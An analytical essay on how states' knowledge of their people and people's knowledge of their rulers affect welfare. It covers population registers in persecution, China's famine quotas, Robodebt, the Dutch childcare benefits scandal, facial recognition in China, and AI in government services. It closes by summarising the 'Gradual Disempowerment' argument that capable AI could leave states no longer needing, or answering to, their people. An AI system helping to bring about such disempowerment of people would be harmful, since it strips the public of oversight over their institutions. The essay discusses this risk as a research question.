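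If a government with very different aims came to power after a trial, researchers could study the system's effects under that government by comparing the places that had won the lottery with those that had lost, provided the losers still lacked the system. In Andhra Pradesh, the lottery decided only the order in which subdistricts received the cards, so this comparison is impossible once the rest have them. The same problem is likely elsewhere, because governments usually want to extend a successful system everywhere.

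## Censuses, statistics and the press

Many of the tools in these trials, such as fingerprint records and property lists, gave officials better information about the public. This does not always lead a government to treat people better, and in Jharkhand it caused poor families to lose food. The people also need to know what their rulers are doing, for example from a newspaper, and a government can become much better at counting its people without letting them learn any more about what it does.

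### Legibility

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott explains why rulers have worked so hard to make their societies legible, meaning easy for officials to identify and measure. An early modern king knew little about his subjects' land, wealth or even names. Villagers measured fields in local units and often had no fixed surname, which worked well enough locally but confused tax collectors from the capital. States gradually imposed land maps, standard measures and permanent surnames. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take surnames from an alphabetical catalogue so that officials could trace each person through the records.

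Scott points out that states need records like these to do almost anything to a large population, whether vaccinating children, collecting taxes or rounding people up. But he does not think legibility causes disasters by itself. The worst ones, he argues, also required planners with boundless confidence in their own designs, an authoritarian government willing to impose them, and a society too weak to resist. This is close to the amplification hypothesis, because legibility gives rulers the means, while their aims and constraints determine the result.

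A register can also protect the people in it. The historian Simon Szreter argued in 2007 that English parish registers, which began in 1538, helped poor people prove they belonged to a parish and so had a claim to relief there. Someone without a birth record may struggle to inherit land or enrol in school.

### Population data in persecution

In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) collected ten cases in which officials used population data in grave human rights abuses, or tried to build systems that would very likely have aided such abuses. Six are from the Holocaust. The other four are the expulsion of Native Americans from their land, forced migration in the Soviet Union, the internment of Japanese Americans and the Rwandan genocide.

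National totals are useful for propaganda and planning but not for finding individuals. Lists of names and addresses are the most dangerous data, and statistics agencies usually promise to keep them secret. They have been less careful with counts for a single village or city block, which can be nearly as useful to the police. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the military maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block, and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with the internment. Congress suspended the confidentiality rules for the war, when people needed their protection. The Bureau long denied handing over any names, but in 2007 Seltzer and Anderson reported that it had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

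In the 1930s, the Belgian administration in Rwanda used a register to fix everyone's identity as Hutu or Tutsi, in support of a policy that favoured Tutsi. The register outlasted both the policy and Belgian rule. In April 1994, local offices were still sending the capital monthly reports that classified residents by ethnicity, and the organisers of the genocide used this information to plan killings.

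Seltzer and Anderson judge that professional zeal and bureaucratic ambition mattered more than ideology in the twentieth-century cases. Several of the people involved were respected statisticians who wanted a more complete data system and saw a war or an occupation as an opportunity to build one. Trained staff therefore do not always bring the better aims that the improvement hypothesis predicts, particularly if their profession values complete records above all. But Seltzer and Anderson looked for cases of abuse, so their list cannot show how often registers lead to abuse.

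### How much the Dutch register explains

The Netherlands is the best-known example. In 1938 the head of its statistics office reported rapid progress on a register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". Under the German occupation, J. L. Lentz, head of the registration office, adapted the register to create special registers of Jews and Roma. In May 1941 Amsterdam's statistics office also mapped where the city's Jews lived. The German history-teaching site Lernen aus der Geschichte reproduces the map.

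A much larger share of the Jewish population died in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France. The figures below come from *General Introduction Part II*, a course by the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure.

| | Jews in the country | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | Up to 75% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | About 40% |
| France | 320,000 | About 25% |

The authorities registered Jews in the Netherlands, Belgium and France, so registration alone cannot explain the gap, although the quality of the Dutch register might. In the Paris region, for example, a census in October 1940 listed about 150,000 Jews, and the police built a card file from it. The countries also differed in many other ways. A civilian administration with strong SS influence ran the Netherlands, while the German army ran Belgium. In France, protests by bishops and others in 1942 made the Vichy government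 less willing to help with deportations. Most Jews in Belgium were recent immigrants, who had less reason to trust officials. Dutch networks for hiding people mostly developed after the deportations began.

A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, which Seltzer and Anderson attribute to refugees avoiding registration. But in Amsterdam, immigrants survived at a higher rate even among people on the 1941 registration list, so avoiding registration can't be the only reason. People who had already fled the Nazis once may have been quicker to go into hiding.

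Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden tijdens de Tweede Wereldoorlog*, distinguishes the claim that registration was essential to the persecution from the weaker claim that it helped. Registration was not essential everywhere. In Lithuania, German units and local collaborators murdered most of the country's Jews within six months of the invasion. They had nothing like the Dutch register and did not need one, because the killers included neighbours who knew their victims.

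The Netherlands had a good register, but Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, found that survival varied widely across the country, and reports that the German security police were much better at hunting down hidden Jews in some areas than in others. In the southern province of Limburg, they caught about 10% of the Jews who hid, roughly a third of the rate in Amsterdam, according to The Forward. A register is most useful for finding people at home. Once they have left, their survival depends more on their hosts, informers and the police. The Dutch register probably made the deportations faster and more complete, but it is still uncertain how much of the gap with Belgium and France it explains.

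#### Refusing to be counted

Some people have opposed censuses because they foresaw such abuses. When Parliament debated the first English census in 1753, the MP William Thornton called the plan "totally subversive of the last remains of English liberty", and opponents feared new taxes and conscription. In West Germany, campaigners against the 1983 census cited the Nazis' use of population records. The Constitutional Court stopped that census and ruled that people have a right to control the use of their personal data. Heldring mentions that Lebanon and Myanmar have recently suspended or postponed censuses over similar fears.

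*Population Registration in Germany, 1842–1945* (2020) describes how the German registers began as a police tool and became central to civilian administration as the state took on more tasks. It argues against treating them mainly as instruments of the Holocaust. Keeping the registers on paper limited how far anyone could search and combine them, a limit that digital records remove.

The surest way to prevent the misuse of sensitive personal information is not to collect it. Soon after the war, the Dutch government removed religion from both its census and its population register. But a government that doesn't record ethnicity will find it harder to detect discrimination. In Britain and the United States, advocates for some minorities have been among the strongest supporters of detailed questions about ethnicity.

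### Grain quotas in China's famine

Rulers can also do great harm by knowing too little. From 1959 to 1961, famine killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people in China, nearly all of them in the countryside. The government had collectivised farming, banned private grain stores and markets, and stopped peasants from leaving their villages, so only the state could help a village that ran out of food.

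Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) find in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* that the countryside still held about 2,330 calories per person per day after the government had taken its share of the 1959 harvest. They estimate that people needed an average of 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy growth, and only 804 to stay alive. The countryside as a whole had enough food, so the shortage must have been in particular places.

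Unexpectedly, death rates during the famine were higher in the provinces that produced more grain per head, a pattern that did not exist in other years. Meng and colleagues used the 1990 census to count survivors born around the time of the famine and found the same pattern within provinces, where the counties best suited to growing grain had lost the most.

They attribute this to how the state set grain quotas. The government estimated in advance what each region would produce, based on past harvests, and what its people needed to eat. It aimed to take the difference, so productive regions owed a larger share of their expected crop. The quota stayed the same even if the harvest failed.

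They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of food. In a normal year region A produces 250 tons and region B 170, but one year in five both harvests are 20% smaller. The government wants everyone to eat equally well on average, so every year it takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B to feed the city.

| Tons of grain (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
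| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The bad harvest comes to 336 tons, enough to give each place 112. Yet people in region A starve, because their harvest has fallen by 50 tons while their quota has stayed the same. Region B loses only 34 tons and gets by. Applying this reasoning to the real provinces, Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43% of the famine's deaths.

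The government could not easily adjust the quotas because it did not know what the harvest had been. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so officials relied on figures that were at least two years old. Most rural areas had no telephone or telegraph, and a committee of about seven men in Beijing made almost every procurement decision. A purge in 1957 had removed many statisticians. Mao Zedong then cut the committee's meetings from twice a week to six times a year. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine in July 1959, the other leaders did not believe him, and the autumn quotas did not reflect his reports.

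Fixed quotas also helped the government, because local leaders could not lower their village's quota by underreporting its harvest. A ruler who cannot trust his officials' reports may therefore choose to ignore them, even though this leaves him unable to respond to a real disaster.

Meng and colleagues describe the problem as weak state capacity, but the Chinese state was weak only in some respects. It could take grain from villages across an enormous country, and in 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts back. If it had been less able to collect grain, region A would have kept more of its food. The state's ability to collect grain did the most harm because it had no equally good way of finding out how much food the villages had left.

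### Officials with reasons to lie

Much of the information that did reach Beijing was false. Reported grain output was 88% too high in 1958 and 59% too high in 1959, according to figures cited in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025). Mao had launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise production quickly, soon after a purge that branded nearly half a million people as "rightists". Many of the victims were officials, and the officials who remained wanted to look loyal.

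In the about 1,400 counties that He and Wu compared, officials were more likely to exaggerate the harvest where the purge had been heavier. They also took more grain there, and more people died. An official who reported a record crop received a quota to match. When officials could not find the grain, they accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes and withheld their rations.

He and Wu write that farmers were left with too little to live on, while Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole had enough. Their survival figure of 804 calories seems very low for people doing farm work. But the 1959 average also exceeded their higher figure, so unequal distribution must have mattered if the production data are roughly right. Meng and colleagues also find that several measures of political zeal explain far less of the variation between provinces than productivity does.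 Purges and rigid quotas could still both have killed many people, since the quotas leave more than half of the deaths unexplained.

Ambition may have had the same effect as fear. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) argued that provincial leaders who were only alternate members of the party's Central Committee took more grain than full members, because they had more to gain from promotion. In 2023, however, the editors of the American Political Science Review, which published it, warned that errors may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) reports an even larger difference between leaders ranked just above and just below the line for full membership. But China had only about two dozen provinces, so few leaders can have been near that line, and the result is weak support for the theory.

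The Soviet government punished statisticians for reporting accurately. Its 1937 census counted millions fewer people than Stalin had led the public to expect, partly because of the famine of 1932–33. The government suppressed the results and arrested leading census officials, some of whom were shot. The next census, in 1939, produced a number more acceptable to the government.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez tested whether autocracies still exaggerate their economic growth. Growing economies usually give off more light at night, which satellites can measure and governments cannot easily fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies report more growth than democracies. Martínez estimates that they overstate annual growth by as much as 35%, so real growth of 3% could be reported as about 4%.

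Autocracies produce less light than democracies for each dollar of reported output, but only after they become too rich for the World Bank's cheapest aid. Until then, a government has a reason to look poor, which offsets the temptation to exaggerate. If the gap came from a difference in the kind of economy, it would be unlikely to appear at just that point. Comparisons between countries that rely on official growth figures will therefore tend to overstate growth under rulers who face few constraints.

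### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the early 1980s that no functioning democracy with a free press has suffered a major famine. Newspapers report hunger in remote districts, so the government hears of it early, and a government that does nothing risks losing the next election. Famines are also fairly cheap to prevent, because they rarely threaten more than a small part of the population, and temporary public jobs can give those people money for food. India had repeated famines under British rule, the last in 1943, but none on that scale after independence.

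Sen claimed that democracy prevents famine, not ordinary hunger. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India would have had almost four million fewer deaths a year if its death rate had been as low as China's in normal times. Every eight years, those extra deaths added up to about as many as China's famine had caused. The steady deaths of malnourished children rarely make headlines the way famine does. China's record shows that a state without a free press can greatly improve health when its rulers make that a priority.

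In 2009 Olivier Rubin challenged Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies, pointing to severe food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005. Sen's supporters can answer that few people died or that the democracy was not functioning properly, but if every famine counts as proof that a democracy was not functioning, the claim can never be disproved. Democracies also tend to be richer, and most autocracies have avoided famine too, so the absence of famines in democracies is only modest evidence that democracy prevented them.

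Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, tested Sen's mechanism inside one democracy. In their model, a politician who cares only about re-election will give drought victims more help if more voters are likely to hear about it. They studied 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992, all of which held elections but differed greatly in newspaper readership.

When food production fell by 10%, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed 1% more public food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28% more. States with higher turnout and closer political competition also responded more. But neither richer states nor those that received more money from the central government distributed more food or spent more on disaster relief. In this case accountability seems to have mattered more than capacity, at least as measured by income and revenue.

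Besley and Burgess found the link between newspaper reading and government help only for papers in regional languages. English and Hindi papers, which cover less local news and which poor people in most states could not read, made no detectable difference. If the link existed only because better-organised societies both read more newspapers and get more from their governments, it should appear for all newspapers. The result is still limited evidence about welfare, because it concerns food distributed rather than lives saved, and even a 2.28% increase is a small response to losing a tenth of the harvest.

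News coverage can also affect help for people who have no vote. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found in 2007 that the American government was less likely to send relief after a foreign disaster that happened during the Olympic Games, when the news had less room for it. The timing of the Games has nothing to do with how badly the victims need help, so this is good evidence that coverage itself affects whether relief is sent.

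Trials that give people information about their government have had less consistent results. In Uganda, Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson (2009) gave villagers report cards on their local clinic and arranged meetings with its staff, and estimated that deaths among children under five fell by a third. Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later ran a much larger trial of a similar programme in Uganda and found no effect on child deaths. Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) combined trials from several countries and found that telling voters about politicians' performance did not, on average, change how they voted.

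What people know about their rulers is more consistently connected with welfare than what rulers know about their people, though the evidence for this is strongest for visible emergencies in places that hold elections. Information alone seems to do little if people cannot act on it or do not expect others to join them. Rulers' knowledge of their people has helped or harmed those people depending on the rulers' aims. China's famine suggests that rulers who silence the public also lose knowledge they need, because villagers and journalists who can complain openly are a check on what officials report.

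### Whether leaders use good evidence

Accurate information also has to change what officials do. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Many officials were willing to pay to see the results of policy studies, and they changed their beliefs after reading them. In another experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

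The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the letters were cheap, offended few people and raised money for the mayor's own administration. A mayor would find it harder to accept evidence that a favourite project had failed. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found in 2023 that policymakers changed their minds more when a programme did better than they expected than when it did worse.

Governments do not always follow even their own evidence. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities tested changes to their letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the result made little difference. They were much more likely to adopt a change to a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one, which suggests that habit mattered more than the findings.

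Since 1980 the Chinese government has tried out hundreds of policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. Few governments have made such a sustained effort to learn. But Shaoda Wang and David Yang found that more than 80% of these experiments took place in richer-than-average areas, and that local leaders hoping for promotion spent extra money to make them succeed. The central government did not fully allow for either problem, so it adopted some policies that had worked only because of the extra spending.

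## AI and automated systems that governments already use

Automation lets a government use its records to make decisions about far more people than its staff could investigate. If those records don't show what an agency needs to know, the agency repeats the same mistake thousands of times. The two best-documented cases come from Australia and the Netherlands, where agencies used software much simpler than today's AI to look for overpaid benefits.

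### Robodebt

Unemployment and student benefits in Australia depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. In July 2015 the government began using an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to find people who had earned more than they reported. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services divided a person's annual earnings from tax records by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. If this average was higher than the earnings the person had reported while on benefits, the department asked the person to prove that their report was right. It demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't, for benefits paid as far back as 2010–11.

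Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all, and then loses her job. She claims a $550 benefit for each of the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
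| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $125 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $550 | $550 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount all year, and hardly anyone on these benefits does. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data and reported in Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, the share with a stable income ranged from less than 3% on youth payments to between 5 and 10% on parenting payments. Among people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

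The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Many were poor, and some went without food to pay. Mothers told a public inquiry about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

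The government later cancelled the debts, promised refunds and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million. Services Australia expects payments that need individual assessment to start only in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme collected.

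The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that income averaging broke social security law and often gave wrong results. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Ministers had approved the scheme in March 2015 based on a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor official advice that it was unlawful.

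In 2021 the Federal Court judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. More evidence has since emerged, and in 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had acted corruptly. One misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and the other misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The commission cleared four other people, including the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet.

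Robodebt increased the department's output at one step of its work but made the department worse at the work overall. The system used record matching and division, not AI in the modern sense. It produced demands for money very efficiently but could not establish whether the recipients owed anything. Staff had previously investigated more of the discrepancies between records themselves, which limited how many people the department could wrongly accuse.

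### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare, and about 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated it. In 2013 the tax authority began using a statistical model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check by hand. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how the model worked.

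Staff gave the model thousands of past applications that they had found correct or incorrect. The model used these to calculate how strongly facts such as a low income, a long distance between home and nursery, or a small payment by the parents predicted an error. Every month it gave each new or changed application a score from 0 to 1. More than 90% scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, and withheld the new benefit or requested increase in the meantime. They saw neither the score nor the reasons for it.

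Between 2014 and 2019, staff checked about 79,000 people the model had selected. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) acknowledged that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them.

The model used nationality directly, partly because of a recent fraud involving Bulgarians and partly because tax authority staff believed that foreign applicants made more mistakes. Lacking Dutch nationality raised a person's score, though never enough by itself to select an application. The effect shrank as staff fed in more correct applications from foreigners, and by October 2018 the tax authority had dropped nationality from the childcare model. But another indicator, the age of a person's citizen number, also reflected nationality because it was meant to show how long the person had been in the country.

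Staff, not the model, decided who lost their benefit, and until the end of 2019 they applied the law with extreme strictness. For example, suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, of which the state should pay €9,000 and the parents €1,000. If the parents paid only €900, staff could reclaim the entire €9,000. A proportionate rule would have reclaimed €90, the state's 90% share of the missing €100.

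Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes parents whom the authority treated as fraudsters over a missing signature. They had to repay everything at once, and officials often refused to tell them what they had done wrong. Some families lost their homes. According to Amnesty, the authority also had to show that the money it seized covered the cost of its fraud detection, so it had a reason to seize money whether or not anyone had committed fraud.

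Amnesty considers the model a small though important part of the scandal. Separate fraud investigations also brought families under suspicion. The finance ministry at first told parliament that those investigators had not used the model's scores, but in April 2022 it admitted that the team screening cases for them had received the scores. Officials had also used the scores to choose addresses for inspection and in work on terrorist financing. Staff had designed the score to find mistakes on forms, but it became a general measure of suspicion, a small example of fungible capacity.

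The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Every parent it recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000. The average payment is about €40,400, according to a document published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament. By the end of 2025 the government had paid out more than €1.7 billion, which implies payments to about 42,000 parents.

The model may have been quite good at finding applications with errors. It was meant partly to protect parents by catching errors before they grew into large debts. But the penalty for a small error was so severe that a more accurate model would have ruined more parents by finding more small errors. Selecting cases more competently could have helped families only if the rules had also changed.

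### Choosing whom to investigate

An agency with limited staff has to choose which cases to investigate, and choosing at random also leads it to investigate innocent people. Denmark uses an algorithm to find people who have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. Amnesty found that 90% of the cases officials opened because of it were not fraud (Fortune, 2024). If one claimant in a hundred breaks this rule, random selection would be wrong 99% of the time, so an algorithm that is right in 10% of cases finds ten times as many violations per investigation. Whether that justifies using it depends mainly on what an investigation does to innocent people. A letter asking for an address is a minor inconvenience, but suspending payments can make someone lose their home.

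Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, gained access to Rotterdam's model for detecting welfare fraud and tested it with invented claimants. The fraud-risk scores rose when the claimant was a mother struggling for money or a migrant man in crowded housing. They rose further when these claimants were also young and spoke Dutch poorly.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model for screening welfare applications, and in 2023 tested it on real ones before deciding whether to adopt it. The city abandoned the model after the pilot. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that the model had wrongly flagged different groups from those the city had worried about, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

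Bias can also come from what an agency sets its software to find. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues (2025) estimated that the US Internal Revenue Service, which does not record race, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. In their simulations, looking for wrongly claimed credits led to more audits of Black claimants, but looking for the largest amounts of unpaid tax did not. A tax authority could therefore collect more money and treat people more equally by changing its audit target, without a more advanced model.

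### Facial recognition and protest in China

All these agencies were at least meant to serve the people they investigated. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied software that helps a government control people who oppose it. They compared records of local unrest in China with government purchasing contracts and found that local governments bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

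The economists tested whether the purchases reduced unrest by studying weather that makes protests more likely, since police can't control the weather. In places that had already bought more facial recognition, the same weather led to less unrest than elsewhere. The firms that won these contracts also later produced more software, including products for commercial customers. Spending on repression thus helped fund innovation, which may help explain how an autocracy could lead in a technology that economists often expect to flourish in free societies.

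The government controlled the camera purchases, though not the weather, and places that bought more cameras may also have improved their policing in other ways. The record of unrest comes from news reports, so a local government that became better at censorship would look more peaceful. Still, the study is better evidence than a simple comparison of places with and without cameras.

It also bears on the release hypothesis, because the threat of protest constrains rulers who face no elections. If the police can identify everyone at a demonstration, fewer people will come, and officials will have less reason to address the grievances behind it. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest but did not test whether officials then governed worse.

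#### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that rulers who use AI to predict opposition cannot escape a "calibration dilemma". The government must choose the level of risk above which the software flags people. If it sets that level low, it punishes many innocent people and makes new enemies, but if it sets the level high, it misses real opponents.

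The dilemma is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an active opponent and the software classifies 99% of people correctly. In a population of a million, it will flag 99 of the 100 active opponents, but also 9,999 other people. Only about 1% of the people it flags will be active opponents.

People also adapt, for example by wearing masks, using code words or moving to private chats, so last year's data become a poor guide to current behaviour. Officials manipulate the system too. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling, as they were on their way to protest about a run on rural banks. Officials who want to look successful may also hide alerts or invent them, much as Chinese county officials once reported grain that didn't exist.

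Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. Suppose there are 100 opponents among a million people. Software that is 99% accurate would flag 99 of them, along with about 10,000 innocent people. At 99.99% accuracy, it would flag the 100 opponents and only about 100 innocent people. Running a second, independent check that is 99% accurate on the first list would do nearly as well, leaving 98 opponents and about 100 others. Independence is hard to achieve when both checks use the same data, and human checks take time, but better technology could reduce these practical limits. A ruler may also care little about false alarms, particularly if the fear they cause keeps people at home.

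The dilemma applies much less to identifying people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known people in controlled settings, and police largely use facial recognition for this after a protest. Their argument is therefore compatible with the findings of Beraja and colleagues. Cameras may deter small local protests without removing the anger behind them. In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions broke out in many Chinese cities at once, and within weeks the government abandoned most of the restrictions. In Iran, women continued to go without headscarves despite cameras that detected them, and the government survived the far larger protests of January 2026 by killing thousands of people.

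### What governments have gained from newer AI

Most evaluations of AI assistants in government offices measure staff time. In 2025 the British Government Digital Service reported on a trial of Microsoft's Copilot by 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product and found no robust evidence that time savings had made its staff more productive. Neither evaluation showed whether the public received better or faster services.

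Saving time on one task may not benefit the public. *AI in government* (Lewis 2026) gives the example of American federal pensions, for which the government keeps paper files underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. AI could quickly extract the information from a scanned file, but someone would still have to find the file and carry it out, so a new pensioner would wait almost as long. *AI, the Public Sector, and Policymaking* (2026) sorts governments' uses of AI into 13 categories and warns that relying on private vendors can make it hard to hold anyone accountable.

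A few studies have measured outcomes for the public, and the best results come from health care. In Sweden's public breast cancer screening programme, a trial led by the radiologist Kristina Lång randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the software chose which scans needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 29% more cancers in this group, with 44% fewer readings.

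Some cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. The trial therefore also counted cancers discovered between screenings, which are often dangerous ones that screening had missed. In the 2026 results, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI group did no worse, and radiologists had far less work. The trial has not shown whether using AI reduces deaths.

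The results in courts are less encouraging. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomly determined whether a judge saw a defendant's risk score before deciding on bail. The score came from a simple points formula. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the score alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made.

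During the pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning to choose who would receive cash aid. It had no register of the poor, so researchers estimated poverty from mobile phone records and satellite images. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that this wrongly excluded 4 to 21% fewer people than paying people in the poorest areas, the alternative the government was considering. A full register of household circumstances would have done better. Most errors would have left someone without help they needed, which is serious, but nobody received a false debt.

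Mistakes are also easier to discover in the Swedish programme than in the fraud systems. Doctors eventually learn about many missed cancers because the patients become ill, and a woman called back unnecessarily soon has a test that clears her. A benefits agency that wrongly accuses someone may record the repayment as a success, and will learn of its mistake only if the person can prove the accusation was wrong.

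### How mistakes came to light

| | Early warning | What brought change | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Official legal advice, 2014 | A test case and new legal advice, 2019 | Refunds and two settlements |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A deputy ombudsman questions the use of nationality, 2013 | Public scandal from 2018, then a court ruling in 2019 | At least €30,000 per recognised parent |
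| Henan health codes | Complaints from depositors, 2022 | Public anger within days | The city of Zhengzhou disciplined five officials |
| Amsterdam's fraud model | The city's own pilot, 2023 | Poor pilot results | The city never adopted the model |

In both large scandals, someone in government had seen a problem before or soon after the system began. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that Australian tribunals also rejected income averaging in many cases. But each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The first level of the tribunal did not routinely publish its decisions, so other people could not easily learn that they had a good case.

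The institutions that should have protected people also failed at first. Officials misled the Australian Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that Robodebt was operating lawfully. The highest Dutch administrative court kept approving the all-or-nothing rule even when its disastrous effects were known, according to a parliamentary inquiry described in Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The court began to require proportionality only in 2019 (Verfassungsblog, 2021).

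Constitutional experts advising the Council of Europe found serious failings in every branch of Dutch government, but thought that the rule of law had eventually worked (*Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands*, 2021). The same was true in Australia, where a court case ended Robodebt and a newly elected government set up the Royal Commission. In Henan, the authorities acted within two weeks, much faster than either democracy. But they chose whom to punish and left the health codes in place, and the depositors had no independent court that could order compensation. Constraints on rulers did not prevent the harm in the two democracies, but they forced the governments to admit it and pay the victims.

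*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu 2026) suggests that digital administration may make such failures harder to see. The title refers to Chinese emperors who formally made every decision but depended on the ministers who chose and drafted their documents. Niu fears that officials who merely approve what AI prepares will become dependent on it in the same way, and that complaints will get lost in the system. In ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, a country was less likely to have a publicly recorded AI failure in a given year after its government had put more services online.

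This evidence is weak. There are only 80 observations, the main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and Niu calls the analysis a plausibility probe. The incident database relies on news reports, so a hidden failure looks the same as no failure. Niu also cites Robodebt as a system that shielded ministers from its effects. But public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, and the government kept the scheme for almost three more years. Although ministers lacked crucial legal advice, newspapers had reported that people were receiving false debts.

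The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms, and give people a clear way to appeal. It also proposed a body that could audit such systems without waiting for victims to complain. In December 2025, the Dutch tax authority submitted a plan for testing its selection tools, more than five years after it withdrew the childcare model. The data protection authority had urgently asked for the plan and sent its assessment to the finance ministry in February 2026 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026).

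## Arguments about institutions that use much more capable AI

Robodebt and the Dutch model each automated one step of an agency's work, and officials did the rest. Newer arguments concern AI that could do nearly all of that work, and could also replace most of the workers who pay taxes and the soldiers who defend the state. No state runs this way yet, so nobody can test these arguments directly. But each relies on a premise about why states have treated people well or badly so far, and history offers evidence about those premises.

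### States that no longer need their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions without a coup or a rebellion by AI. States have served their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does their work better and more cheaply, competition will push governments and firms to use it, and both will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections alone would then protect the public. They also expect the changes to reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

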